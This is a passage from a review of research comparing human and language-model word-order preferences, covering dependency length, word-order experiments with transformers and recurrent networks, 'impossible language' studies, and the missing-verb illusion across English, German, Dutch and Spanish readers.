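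The coefficients for total length are the most informative result. Among orders with equally long last phrases, the original tends to have a shorter total length if the coefficient is negative and a longer one if it is positive. A writer who cared only about the last phrase would produce a coefficient of zero, because total length would add no information.

The coefficient is negative in all the human text and positive for all six models, though it is practically zero for ChatGPT-5.5. Singh and Ranjan conclude that the models control the position before the verb but have no general preference for short dependencies. That would be an important difference from people, since a human-like memory limit should make long dependencies less likely anywhere in the sentence.

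One possible weakness of the result is that the two measurements overlap, because a long last phrase also adds to the total. In the 2024 study, their correlation was about 0.70 in every language. When two predictors overlap this much, adding one to a regression can change the sign of the other's coefficient. Random error is unlikely to explain the sign here, because it is the same for all six models and the 2024 study found that the overlap made the coefficients only modestly less certain.

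A systematic error is more plausible. The regression assumes that each extra word in the last phrase matters equally, but going from one word to three may matter more than going from eleven to thirteen. If so, the regression would exaggerate the effect of very long last phrases, and a positive coefficient for total length could partly correct for this. The problem would be worst where the last phrase matters most, as it does for most of the models. Researchers could rule it out by comparing only orders whose last phrases are the same length.

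Grammar could also produce a positive coefficient. Once "there" is next to the verb in the prisoners sentence, the writer can put either the prisoners or the weapons first. Starting with the subject follows normal Hindi order but gives a total of 10 instead of 8. If models follow normal order more rigidly than people do, they will often produce the order with the longer total without favoring long dependencies. A tendency to put short phrases first would have the same effect, and Zhang and colleagues found that tendency in small simulated networks even when the language was verb-final.

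The coefficient for total length is −0.18 in newspapers, almost the same as in casual conversation, so the difference between speech and writing does not explain the sign.

The monologues are harder to interpret. Both measurements identified the original less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and the last phrase had a slightly positive coefficient in the joint regression. Singh and Ranjan suggest that extreme memory load disrupts the shortcut, but they did not measure memory load. The monologues are also their smallest sample, with only 791 original sentences, and automatic parsers can misread unedited speech. The evidence that Hindi speakers use the shortcut in speech therefore comes from the conversations and broadcasts.

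The models clearly reproduce people's habit of putting the short phrase last, and most exaggerate it. Distribution matching can explain the exaggeration if models favor the most likely wording. If people put the short phrase last in 70 percent of cases, a model that always produced the more common order would put it last every time. The evidence that models lack the broader human preference is weaker, because the effect in people is small and the regression may distort it.

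### Choices between English word orders

Researchers can also measure a model's preferences by comparing the probabilities it gives to two versions of a sentence, without having it generate any text.

Futrell and Levy (2018), in *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?*, compared the word order preferences of two LSTMs with those of people. English speakers normally say "announced a book on Thursday", but if the description of the book is very long, "on Thursday" can come before it, which linguists call heavy noun phrase shift. Making the object long moved both networks toward the shifted order, by 4.0 bits in one and 2.0 bits in the other. A simpler model that used only the last few words showed no reliable effect. Neither network's preference changed as much as people's ratings did.

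Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025), in *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, tested 12 transformers from 2024 or earlier on heavy noun phrase shift and three other choices:

- **Particle movement:** "looked up her question" or "looked her question up"
- **Dative alternation:** "sent her a gift" or "sent a gift to her"
- **Multiple prepositional phrases:** "went to the mall with my sister" or "went with my sister to the mall"

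The researchers built nearly 400,000 artificial sentences with phrases of different lengths and added 698 from real text. For 500 pairs, 126 English speakers rated which version sounded more natural. The table shows the rank correlations between those ratings and the models' preferences. A correlation of 1 would mean a model ranked the pairs exactly as people did. "Instruct" marks a version of Llama-3 further trained to follow instructions.

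| Choice | Range across 12 models | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noun phrase shift | 0.26–0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Particle movement | 0.13–0.43 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Dative alternation | 0.26–0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Multiple prepositional phrases | 0.22–0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

All the correlations were positive, but most were moderate, even though the researchers removed the pairs on which people disagreed most. Particle movement was the weakest case. As the object grew longer, the models at first increasingly favored the shifted order, but beyond a certain length, extra words made them favor it less. Futrell and Levy found a clear length effect with particles in both their networks, so the artificial sentences may partly explain this result.

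Instruction training lowered the correlation in 10 of 12 comparisons, although Tur and colleagues had expected it to make the models more human-like. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently closer to people either. These results fit distribution matching, since the closest match usually came from models trained only to predict text, and later training moved them away from that task.

The researchers also compared several measures of phrase length. Syllable counts usually explained the models' preferences better than counts of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a transformer processes. In heavy noun phrase shift, all the measures together explained 65 percent of the variation in one GPT-2 model's preferences. Leaving out tokens reduced this to 63 percent, and leaving out syllables reduced it to 54 percent. A limit on how much a transformer can handle should depend on the number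 of tokens, so the models may instead have learned a pattern that comes from human speech. However, Tur and colleagues caution that syllable counts may only help to identify particular words and phrases.

The tests show that models respond to phrase length roughly as people do. Because the tests use only English, they don't show whether the models learned to put short phrases first or to keep dependencies short.

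### Dependency length in generated text

In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) measured dependencies in whole texts. They gave six models the headlines and opening words of *New York Times* articles newer than the models. In sentences of 21 to 30 words, the average dependency was 3.64 words long in the human text and between 3.51 and 3.62 in the models' text.

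The journalists' sentences had slightly longer dependencies on average than the models' because the journalists used structures that require longer ones. Their word order was still more efficient. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues scored each sentence with Ω, which compares its word order with the best and the average order for the same structure, and the human sentences came closer to the best.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and later comparisons give mixed results. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts Generated by Humans* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) compared human text with the output of 11 models released between 2019 and 2024. On its measure, dependency length averaged 2.41 in human text and 2.37 to 2.44 for GPT-4, depending on the settings. But GPT-4's sentences were shorter, at about 19 words compared with about 24 in the human text. Since longer sentences usually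 have longer dependencies, the similar averages don't show that GPT-4 orders words as efficiently as people.

The settings used to generate text can affect the result more than the choice of model. GPT-2 averaged 5.15 when it always chose the most likely next word, which led to repetitive text and sentences of about 80 words. The same network, with the same memory, averaged 2.56 when it chose words partly at random.

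In the master's thesis *A Comparative Study of Linguistic Complexity in Human and AI-Generated English Essays*, 貝瀬 (2026) reports that dependencies were shorter in GPT-4o's essays than in those by native English speakers, but longer than in those by Japanese learners.

A translation study included more recent models and a verb-final language. In *Relative-to-human benchmark Cognitive Divergence and semantic comprehensibility in Chinese–Uyghur LLM translation*, Zuo, Wang and Yibulayin (2026) had six models, including ChatGPT-5, translate 213 sentences of a Chinese political report into Uyghur. No model's average dependency length differed significantly from that of the official human translation. However, the paper gives two figures for the human average, 2.95 and 2.65. All six models have shorter dependencies than the human translator if the average is 2.95, but five have longer ones if it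 is 2.65.

Two sentences with similar average dependency lengths can also differ in basic structure. In one of their examples, ChatGPT-5's translation left out the main verb, but its average dependency length was 4.14, close to the human version's 4.17.

Studies more consistently find that model text varies less than human text. GPT-4o's essays fell within a narrower range than the human ones. In *Domain Regeneration* (2025), models rewrote encyclopedia articles, news and online explanations, and on most measures the new texts had a smaller spread and fewer extreme values than the originals. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human authors differed more from one another than from a model, which it describes as resembling an "average" human author.

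We would expect a system that favors common wordings to write less varied sentences, and the same tendency could explain why most of the models overuse the Hindi shortcut. The reduced variation doesn't look like the effect of a human memory limit, because people have that limit and still write more varied sentences.

### Where a model's preference comes from

If a model orders words the way people do, it has learned something more general than a list of common phrases. Futrell and Levy's networks, for example, responded to the length of whole phrases in ways that a model limited to short word sequences could not fully match. But this similarity doesn't show why the model prefers those word orders, so researchers also need to change the training text.

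Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained small transformers on about 88 million words of English. Models trained on ordinary text chose between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog" partly by length, putting the shorter phrase first. They then removed these constructions from the training text, along with all others that put two phrases after the verb. Models trained on the remaining text still favored putting the shorter phrase first.

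The models learned to prefer short phrases first from other parts of the English text, which also tend to put short phrases first. When Yao and colleagues rearranged the training sentences so that long phrases increasingly came first, the preference gradually disappeared. The models might still have had a weak memory limit or learning bias, but it was not strong enough to keep the human order once the text favored the opposite one.

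## Do models favor human-like word order without human examples to copy?

Yao and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly training text shapes a model's preferences, but not which order a model would prefer if the text favored neither. To find that out, researchers have to remove the human preference from the training text.

One way to test this is to invent a small language in which two word orders are equally common. A network that only matches the distribution of its training material should use each order half the time. If it drifts toward one, the cause must be the network or its task. Researchers have also deleted single constructions from human text, and scrambled English into languages that nobody speaks to see how much harder they are to learn. These methods can reveal a preference that a model didn't copy. They are less useful for showing whether the preference comes from a learning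 bias or a memory limit, because forgetting would also make distant words harder to connect.

### Networks that give directions

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, trained LSTMs to describe and follow routes on a grid. Each segment of a route becomes a phrase with a direction and a number of steps. In the local language, the two parts of a phrase stay together, as in "first left first 2 second right second 1". In the long-distance language, another phrase can also come between them, as in "first left second right second 1 first 2". The repeated "first" shows that "left" and "2" belong to the same phrase.

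The networks learned the local language faster, both as speakers and as listeners. The long-distance language allows more sentences for each route, which alone could make it harder to learn, so the researchers also compared versions with equal numbers of sentence patterns. The local language was still easier. The researchers then trained a chain of networks, each learning from the output of the one before. The first network trained on equal numbers of split and unsplit phrases, but later networks came to favor the unsplit ones.

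This apparent preference for short dependencies could not have come from human text, but it may only reflect the order of the networks' input. Zhang and colleagues point out that the networks received each route as an ordered sequence, and splitting a phrase disturbs that order. Such preferences can also be quite unlike human ones. Without attention, the networks learned most easily when the sentence described the route backward.

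### Speakers and listeners with a mixed language

Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by giving their networks meanings with no order. Each meaning consists of an action, who does it, whom it happens to, and a description of one of the two. The miniature languages follow those in Fedzechkina's experiments with people. Nouns have different forms as subjects and objects, so either the subject or the object can come first. The table shows the two orders in each language for a scene in which Jerry, who is by a frozen river, chases Tom. The totals include only the distances from the verb to the two names.

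| Language | Order of phrases | Sentence | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-initial | Long, short | chase Jerry by frozen river Tom | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Verb-initial | Short, long | chase Tom Jerry by frozen river | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Verb-final | Long, short | frozen river by Jerry Tom chase | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Verb-final | Short, long | Tom frozen river by Jerry chase | 5 + 1 = 6 |

Each speaker and listener first learned from examples in which half the sentences had short dependencies and half had long ones. Pairs then communicated, and the speaker's reward increased with the probability the listener gave to the intended meaning. While communicating, speakers could change the language if that helped the listener.

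In the first experiment, the long phrase was sometimes the subject and sometimes the object. After learning from examples, speakers used short dependencies about half the time, as distribution matching predicts. During communication, each speaker settled on either subject-first or object-first order. A fixed order gives short dependencies for only half of the scenes, so the average stayed near 50 percent. People in Fedzechkina's experiment faced the same conflict and still moved toward short dependencies.

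The second experiment removed the conflict by always attaching the description to the subject. By the end of training, speakers of the verb-initial language produced short dependencies 89 percent of the time, and 38 of the 40 training runs favored them. But speakers of the verb-final language came to produce mostly long dependencies. Both groups had learned to say the short phrase first, so the verb-initial result is not strong evidence for dependency length minimization.

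Zhang and colleagues also gave some speakers half as many internal units, as a rough stand-in for limited memory. Halfway through communication, this had raised the share of short dependencies by 21 percentage points in the verb-initial language and lowered it by 9 points in the verb-final one. The smaller networks tended more to start with the short phrase, whether or not that shortened dependencies. Reducing capacity therefore doesn't automatically produce the human pattern.

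Hiding one word in ten from the listener raised the share of short dependencies by about 6 percentage points in both languages by the end of training. Lossy-context surprisal predicts an increase, since a listener can more easily recover a missing word when related words remain nearby. But the effect was much too small to overcome the short-first tendency in the verb-final language.

### A listener who cannot wait

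Only the third experiment produced a consistent preference for short dependencies. The listener now had to guess the whole meaning after every word, and the speaker's reward was the average over all those guesses:

reward = (1/n) × Σ log p(meaning | first t words)

The sum covers every position t in a sentence of n words, so a speaker gains by choosing an order that lets the listener make good guesses before the sentence ends. These speakers ended up producing short dependencies 35 points more often than speakers with an ordinary listener in the verb-initial language, and 48 points more often in the verb-final language, where they produced almost nothing else.

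A preference for saying informative words early, whatever their distance from the verb, would not explain the word order in both languages. A name is one of ten, while each word in the description is one of only three or four, so a name usually gives the listener more information. This preference would therefore lead speakers of both languages to start with a name. Speakers of the verb-initial language did mention both names before the description, but speakers of the verb-final language began with "frozen river" instead of "Tom".

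Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping the verb and the two names together reduces temporary ambiguity. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it's less obvious how keeping them together would help when both orders put the verb last. The experiment shows that pressure to interpret words as they arrive can produce short dependencies, but it doesn't show exactly how.

It also doesn't show that the pressure works through a memory limit, because the impatient listener has the same kind of memory as the ordinary one and differs in how early it must guess. Limited memory may still be necessary, since these networks compress all earlier input into one running summary. The researchers tested the impatient listener only with a simple recurrent network. A version with gates that control what the network keeps or discards didn't learn to communicate reliably with such a listener, and the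 researchers could not adapt the simulation to transformers.

A transformer language model also makes a prediction after every word, but it learns to predict sentences that people have already arranged. Its training doesn't reward it for choosing an order that would make a listener's task easier.

### Transformers and an invented language

The closest test of transformers is in Yiyun Zhao's doctoral thesis, *How to probe linguistic knowledge and bias* (2022). As Zhang and colleagues describe it, Zhao tested transformers that had already learned English from large amounts of text. The models preferred orders that keep dependencies short in English, but did not show this preference when producing sentences in an artificial language that partly resembled English.

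Distribution matching predicts this difference, since the models had human examples to follow in English but not in the new language. Zhao attributed the difference largely to the transformers' lack of an explicit memory limit. That may be part of the reason, but the recurrent speakers in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment had limited memories and still chose long dependencies in the verb-final language. The lack of a preference is also weak evidence on its own, because a model that has barely learned a language may not show any preferences it has.

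People in such experiments do carry a preference for short dependencies into the new language, though Zhao, Torres and Fedzechkina (2021) report that experience affects how strong it is (*Preferences for shorter dependencies in miniature language learning are modulated by the statistics of the learners' first language*). People and transformers therefore differ in degree as well as in kind.

The models that generated Hindi put a short phrase directly before the verb, whereas Zhang and colleagues' recurrent networks, using a verb-final language with no human examples to copy, put the long phrase there. Transformers and recurrent networks may have different biases. But if transformers share the recurrent networks' bias toward putting short phrases first, training on Hindi text was enough to override it.

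### Deleting a construction from English

An invented language is very small, so a network's success on it may be weak evidence about a model trained on millions of sentences. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trained models on ordinary English, breaking up only the noun phrases with several modifiers. The models still preferred "two fluffy dogs" to "fluffy two dogs". English normally puts adjectives closest to the noun, then numerals, then demonstratives such as "these". In an earlier survey, 472 of 576 languages follow the same principle, including some that put the modifiers after the noun.

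The researchers trained five models at each of three sizes, from 52 million to 350 million parameters, and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases. Model size made no significant difference, but the type of phrase mattered more. For phrases with a demonstrative and a numeral, such as "these two dogs", the small and medium models chose the normal order in 94 percent of cases and the large ones in 80 percent.

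The obvious question is whether the remaining text still gave the order away. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld examined several possibilities:

- **Word associations.** Particular adjectives tend to occur with particular nouns, while "these" goes with almost any plural noun. A model might place the word most strongly associated with the noun closest to it. On average the associations do run in the right direction, but they predicted the models' choices in only 52 to 54 percent of cases.
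- **Frequency.** Adjectives were by far the most common modifiers and demonstratives the rarest, so the models' strongest preference did not involve the most familiar combination.
- **Phrases that escaped the filter.** In "those two were very fast", the numeral stands in for a noun and follows a demonstrative. The researchers found no such phrases in the training text.
- **Modifiers after the noun.** The text contained about 66,000 numerals after nouns, as in "step 5", and about 30,000 adjectives, but no demonstratives. A model could infer that demonstratives belong at the front. This would help with "these two dogs", but it should help equally with "these fluffy dogs", where the preference was weakest.

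A more serious possibility is that models learned the order from articles. The filter did not count "the" and "a" as modifiers, so phrases such as "the two dogs" and "a fluffy dog" stayed in the text. "The" appears in much the same places as "these", and "a" in much the same places as "one". A model that treats these words alike could work out most of the normal order from phrases it had seen. This doesn't explain every detail, since "the fluffy dogs" should also have made "these fluffy dogs" easy.

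Indirect evidence could therefore explain the preference, and Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledge that their text may contain some. Until researchers rule it out, the experiment doesn't show that the models would prefer the human order regardless of what text they were trained on. Researchers could test this with Yao and colleagues' method by moving the articles to unusual positions in the remaining text, retraining the models, and seeing whether the preference disappears.

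### Languages that people could not learn

Noam Chomsky and several other linguists have argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. An impossible language breaks rules that all human languages are supposed to follow, for example by placing a word according to a count instead of the sentence's structure. If the linguists are right, models have no learning bias that favors human-like languages.

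*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by rewriting an English corpus in unnatural ways and training GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, from scratch on each version. It measured learning by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In every group of versions, the model trained on the one closest to ordinary English had the lowest perplexity, although some differences were very small.

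*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to much larger models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on a rewritten language than on a matching version of English. The Llama model has 3 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 14 billion, compared with about 0.1 billion for GPT-2. A dash means there is no result.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
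|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for each sentence | +84% | +92% | +39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Even-numbered words first, then odd-numbered ones | +30% | +15% | +10% |
| Everything after a random point reversed | +10% | +7% | +3% |
| Whole sentence reversed | +1% | −0.5% | – |
| Verb ending moved four words later | +33% | +13% | +1% |
| Verb ending moved four tokens later | +8% | +0.2% | – |

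Kallini and colleagues think the models favor information locality, where words that help predict each other are close together. The GPT-2 results fit this explanation well. Reversing a sentence leaves the distance between any two words unchanged, and it barely raised perplexity. Perplexity rose a lot when the odd-numbered words were moved to the end, which separates every pair of neighbors. Shuffling words within small windows raised perplexity more as the windows grew from three tokens to five and then ten.

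Locality may also explain part of the result for verb endings. Kallini and colleagues replaced the usual ending of a present-tense verb with a separate marker and placed it either right after the verb or four words later. Models had more difficulty with the second version, which the researchers interpret as a bias against counting. But the marker is also further from its verb in that version, so the experiment can't distinguish a bias against counting from a preference for nearby words.

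### Objections and replications

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) disputes Kallini and colleagues' argument. It argues that failure on a random shuffle proves little, because almost any learner would struggle with a language that has no predictable order. Success is more informative, because a model that easily learns a language people can't learn doesn't learn the way people do. A language with every sentence reversed is a possible example, although Kallini and colleagues themselves say that such a language might be syntactically plausible.

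The objection is a fair criticism of models as theories of human learning, but it doesn't show that models have no bias. A model can favor local languages and still lack whatever makes counting rules unnatural for people.

A second problem is that Kallini and colleagues used only English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) compared languages from several families and found that models do not learn every real language better than every impossible one. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) is more negative and reports that models learn each real language about as easily as its own impossible variants. It concludes that models lack the learning biases that shaped human languages, though this assumes that perplexity is a good measure of how easily a model learns.

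Perplexity depends on how a tokenizer divides words and how much information each piece carries, and both vary between languages for reasons unrelated to word order. A scrambled version of one language could easily have a lower perplexity than the normal version of another. Comparing a language with its own scrambled form avoids most of this problem, so the failure to find a difference there is the stronger evidence against a general bias.

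Researchers also have no agreed scale of impossibility. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking arbitrary because it doesn't specify which linguistic rules each language breaks, or how many. The paper argues that strong claims in either direction are premature without such a measure. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) defends the general method and proposes starting with clear cases, then comparing languages that differ in a single property. It acknowledges that the method doesn't establish in advance which languages are impossible.

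Studies disagree even on clear cases such as reversed sentences. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained GPT-2 on natural sentences and on reversed ones. The final loss, the average surprisal that training reduces, was 0.83 for natural sentences and 1.81 for reversed ones. Kallini and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both found reversal almost harmless. The 2026 study trained only one model per language, so some of the gap could be due to chance, but a gap this large more likely reflects differences in the data or setup.

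### What larger models can learn

In the table above, larger models generally show smaller gaps. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which most of the rewritten languages preserve. The exception is the random shuffle, which destroys information that no model can recover and whose gap did not shrink as models within each family grew.

The larger models, however, had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the rewritten English. Ziv and colleagues estimate that the Llama model's training text corresponds to more than 800,000 years of what a child hears. Such a model has already learned English and mainly has to learn how the researchers rearranged it. The results show that large models can adapt to many impossible languages, but not that they would learn them as easily as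 English if trained from scratch.

The gaps did not close completely. For the fixed shuffle, the largest model's perplexity was still 17 percent higher than for English, a difference of about 0.23 bits per token. We can't say how much of that comes from a lasting preference for local order and how much from extensive training on English.

Ziv and colleagues consider a different use of such comparisons. Even if current models are poor theories of the human mind, they might stand in for a better theory in which people learn language without strong built-in knowledge of grammar. If models found the patterns of real languages easier to learn than unattested ones, such a theory might explain why languages have those patterns. Ziv and colleagues conclude that, for the phenomena they examine, current models give this idea no support.

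Adding human-like limits to models may bring their word-order preferences closer to the patterns found in human languages. In *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (2024), Kuribayashi and colleagues trained models on artificial languages with different word orders and compared the models' perplexities with how common those orders are around the world. Models with human-like constraints tended to have lower perplexity on common orders. These constraints included limited memory, a bias toward grammatical structure and particular ways of building that structure word by word. The result supports the idea that processing limits helped to shape languages. Because the researchers had to build the constraints into the models, it doesn't show that ordinary transformers have them.

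### Why a locality bias is not a memory limit

A preference for nearby words can look like forgetting, because both make distant connections harder. But the preference is a learning bias, so it affects how much training a model needs to master a pattern. Once the model has mastered it, distance may cause no further difficulty. By contrast, a memory limit affects every sentence, however well the person knows the language. Even after decades of practice with English relative clauses, adults slow down at a verb that is far from its object.

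Kallini and colleagues found evidence inside their models that the unnatural rule took longer to learn but did not make the models lose information. They swapped internal activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see where each model kept the information it needed for the verb ending. All the models carried that information from the subject to the ending in the same way, including those that had to place the ending four words late. The model with the natural ending learned to do this earlier in training.

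Kallini and colleagues suggest that locality arises in GPT models from training them to predict the next word, and in people from processing language in real time. In ordinary text, the nearest words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one, so a network can reduce its errors quickly by learning to use them first, even if it has a perfect record of everything earlier.

To detect a memory limit as well, researchers would need to train a model until it handles distant and nearby connections equally well, then make the test sentences more demanding without making them less familiar. For example, they could vary how similar the nouns are while keeping every distance the same. Interference would explain why similar nouns cause more errors, whereas a locality bias would not, so nested sentences are a natural place to look for interference.

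## Is the missing-verb illusion caused by memory or by language statistics?

Nested sentences produce one error that looks like a clear case of forgetting. English readers often fail to notice that the second of these sentences, both shortened from the standard example, lacks a verb:

- The apartment that the maid who the service had sent was cleaning was well decorated.
- The apartment that the maid who the service had sent was well decorated.

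The first sentence is grammatical. It means that the service sent the maid, the maid was cleaning the apartment, and the apartment was well decorated. The second has three nouns that need verbs but only two verbs, so "the maid" is left without one. Yet English speakers rate it at least as highly as the first. The linguist Janet Fodor noticed this missing-verb illusion, and Lyn Frazier described it in 1985.

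German and Dutch readers usually find a sentence with all its verbs easier to read in their own languages than one with a verb missing. A memory limit that everyone shares can't explain this difference by itself, but differences in the languages' statistics might. If statistics are enough to cause the illusion, a language model could learn it from text without a memory limit.

### A forgotten verb

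Gibson and Thomas, who measured the illusion in 1999, proposed that readers forget one of the verbs they expect. A reader who has reached "the service" is expecting three verbs. In Gibson and Thomas's theory, holding an expectation takes up one memory unit for each new person or thing mentioned since it arose.

In *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010) calculate how much memory readers need to keep track of the verbs they expect. The verb for the maid takes 2 units, and remembering that it needs an object takes another 2. The verb for the service and its object take 1 unit each. The theory assumes that the main verb takes none. The total of 6 units is more than readers can manage, so they drop the expectation that takes the most memory, the verb for the maid.

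A reader who has done this expects only two more verbs. In the complete sentence, "had sent" and "was cleaning" meet both expectations, so the reader doesn't expect "was well decorated". The reader should therefore slow down at the last verb or just after it, and find the ungrammatical sentence easier.

Gibson's later dependency locality theory also predicts that the complete sentence is harder, but only because it has more words to connect. The theory assumes that every expected verb takes up the same amount of memory, so it gives no reason why readers would forget the middle one in particular.

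### Opposite results in English and German

Vasishth and colleagues tested the prediction by timing people as they read sentences such as "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", in which the word meanings give no clue about who did what. The ungrammatical versions left out the middle verb, "hurt".

In the first experiment, 49 English speakers pressed a key to reveal each word. Judging by the regression coefficient, they took about a third longer on the word after the last verb when the sentence was complete than when it was missing a verb. The illusion also appeared when the researchers put other words between the verbs and when they tracked readers' eye movements. People read the ungrammatical sentences more easily but did not understand them well. In the first experiment, they answered 66 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly after those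 sentences and 58 percent after the complete ones, although the researchers had not designed the questions to test the illusion.

German speakers reading German showed the reverse. In the word-by-word task, they spent roughly 15 percent longer on the last verb and the word after it when the middle verb was missing. In an eye-tracking experiment, they also spent longer rereading the last verb of the ungrammatical sentences.

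Vasishth and colleagues suggest that German readers have more practice than English readers at waiting for a verb, because German puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause. This practice may help them keep expecting a verb for longer. On this view, memory limits still cause the English illusion, but experience with a language changes how much its readers forget.

Punctuation could also explain the difference. German requires commas around relative clauses, so a reader could detect the missing verb by counting commas. The researchers added commas to the English sentences in two further experiments and report that the illusion remained. In the second, the coefficients in the results table have the opposite sign from the text's description, probably because of a coding slip. Even if the result holds, it doesn't rule out commas as a cause in German, because English readers have less reason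 to rely on them.

### Dutch and German readers in English

Dutch helps settle the question because its subordinate clauses also put the verb last but don't require commas. *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses* (Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth, 2016) tested Dutch speakers in Dutch, then Dutch and German speakers in English. The table combines its results with those of Vasishth and colleagues.

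| Native language | Language of the sentences | Version that people read more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | Complete |
| German | German | Missing a verb |
| Dutch | Dutch | Missing a verb |
| German | English | Complete |
| Dutch | English | Complete |

Dutch readers noticed the missing verb without the help of commas, but both Dutch and German readers lost this advantage when reading English. If years of reading clauses that end in verbs had improved their memory, that should have helped them in English too, especially since other studies have found that bilingual people have the same working-memory capacity in both languages.

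Frank and colleagues conclude that the illusion depends on the language people are reading. Three verbs in a row are much rarer in English than in Dutch or German. Someone who knows English well has learned not to expect a third verb after two others, and so finds it surprising even where the grammar requires it.

The Dutch result was fairly weak by itself, since the slowdown only just reached statistical significance, on a single word. The Dutch sentences also had subject relative clauses, such as "the daughter who found the sister", which are usually easier than the object relative clauses in the English sentences, such as "the daughter who the sister found", in which the sister does the finding. Frank and colleagues reply that readers had to keep track of the same number of nouns and verbs in both languages.

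Frank and Ernst (2018), in *Judgements about double-embedded relative clauses differ between languages*, addressed both problems better by using object relative clauses in both Dutch and English and asking people to rate the sentences. In one experiment, 30 Dutch speakers rated the comprehensibility of sentences in both languages on a scale from 1 to 7. In Dutch, complete sentences averaged 4.18 and those without the middle verb averaged 3.33. In English, the averages were 4.00 and 3.93.

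### Is a second language simply harder?

Dutch and German speakers may have lost their advantage when reading English because reading a second language takes up more working memory. If so, memory limits could still explain the missing-verb illusion.

The 2016 results provide some evidence against the idea that weaker English skills cause the illusion. The Dutch group averaged 28 out of 30 on an English test and the German group averaged 20, yet the Dutch group had the stronger illusion. However, the Dutch students were studying English and had probably read more of it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of exposure.

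*The missing-VP effect in readers of English as a second language* (Frank, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) tested the memory and exposure explanations by tracking the eyes of 58 native English speakers and 124 Dutch speakers as they read English. It also measured the Dutch speakers' skill in English and how much they used it. If exposure causes the illusion, it should be stronger in native speakers, but the study found no reliable difference between the groups. Among the Dutch speakers, there was some evidence that the illusion was stronger in people with less skill, as the memory explanation predicts, and very weak evidence that it was stronger in people with more exposure.

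The researchers tentatively conclude that both matter. The evidence is too weak to show how much each one matters, partly because people who used more English were also better at it (a correlation of 0.62), which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### A network that learned both languages

Frank and colleagues' 2016 study also included a recurrent network that Frank had trained on more than 10 million Dutch and English sentences. The table gives the network's average surprisal at the last verb of the experimental sentences and at the word after it.

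| Language | Word | Complete sentence | Missing a verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Last verb | 15.62 | 15.88 |
| Dutch | Next word | 3.49 | 4.40 |
| English | Last verb | 14.18 | 13.59 |
| English | Next word | 2.46 | 2.15 |

At the word after the last verb, surprisal was higher for the ungrammatical sentences in Dutch and for the grammatical sentences in English. A single network therefore reproduced the reversal after learning from text in the two languages. At the last verb, neither difference was statistically reliable.

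The Dutch result fits the human data well, because the word after the last verb is the first point at which the sentence is clearly ungrammatical. The English result appears at the wrong word. People reading English word by word also slowed down on the word after the last verb, but delays in this kind of reading often appear one word late. In the earlier eye-tracking experiment, English speakers had trouble at the last verb itself, so the network should have shown a clear difference there.

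The network's results also can't show that statistics are enough without a memory limit, because the network's memory is poor. A simple recurrent network's predictions often depend too little on words from much earlier. A reader with exact memory would expect the third verb even though three verbs in a row are rare, so that rarity can only mislead a reader or network that has lost the earlier nouns or isn't making full use of them.

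### Evidence that neither explanation is enough

If memory overload causes the illusion, a heavy enough load should produce it in German. Mertzen, Jäger and Vasishth tested this in *German Relative Clauses* by adding a third embedded clause, so that four nouns each needed a verb. A missing verb slowed readers just as much in these sentences as in those with two embedded clauses, which is evidence against a simple overload explanation.

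In the same experiments, German readers still judged about half of the sentences without the verb to be grammatical, compared with about 90 percent of the complete ones. Häussler and Bader also found the illusion in German reading times when the whole sentence followed a phrase like "I believe that". In such sentences, all three verbs come at the end of their clauses, which may make them easier to confuse.

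French is an awkward case for an explanation based on word order. French speakers, like English speakers, rate sentences without the middle verb as easier to understand, but there is some evidence that they read the complete sentences faster, as German speakers do. Ratings and reading times may therefore measure partly different things.

Spanish allows a more controlled test, because the subject of a relative clause can come before or after its verb. In *The Missing VP Illusion in Spanish*, Pañeda and Lago (2024) used this to reduce the number of consecutive verbs from three to two while keeping the same nesting. They found the illusion, and its strength depended on the number of consecutive verbs, as the statistical explanation predicts.

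Spanish readers may have learned this from sentences with one embedded clause and applied it to sentences with two, which they can't have seen often. Pañeda and Lago searched texts from Spain published since 2010 and found no sentences with the doubly embedded structure they were testing. With a single embedded clause, they found 436 examples that put the subject after the verb and only 32 that put it before.

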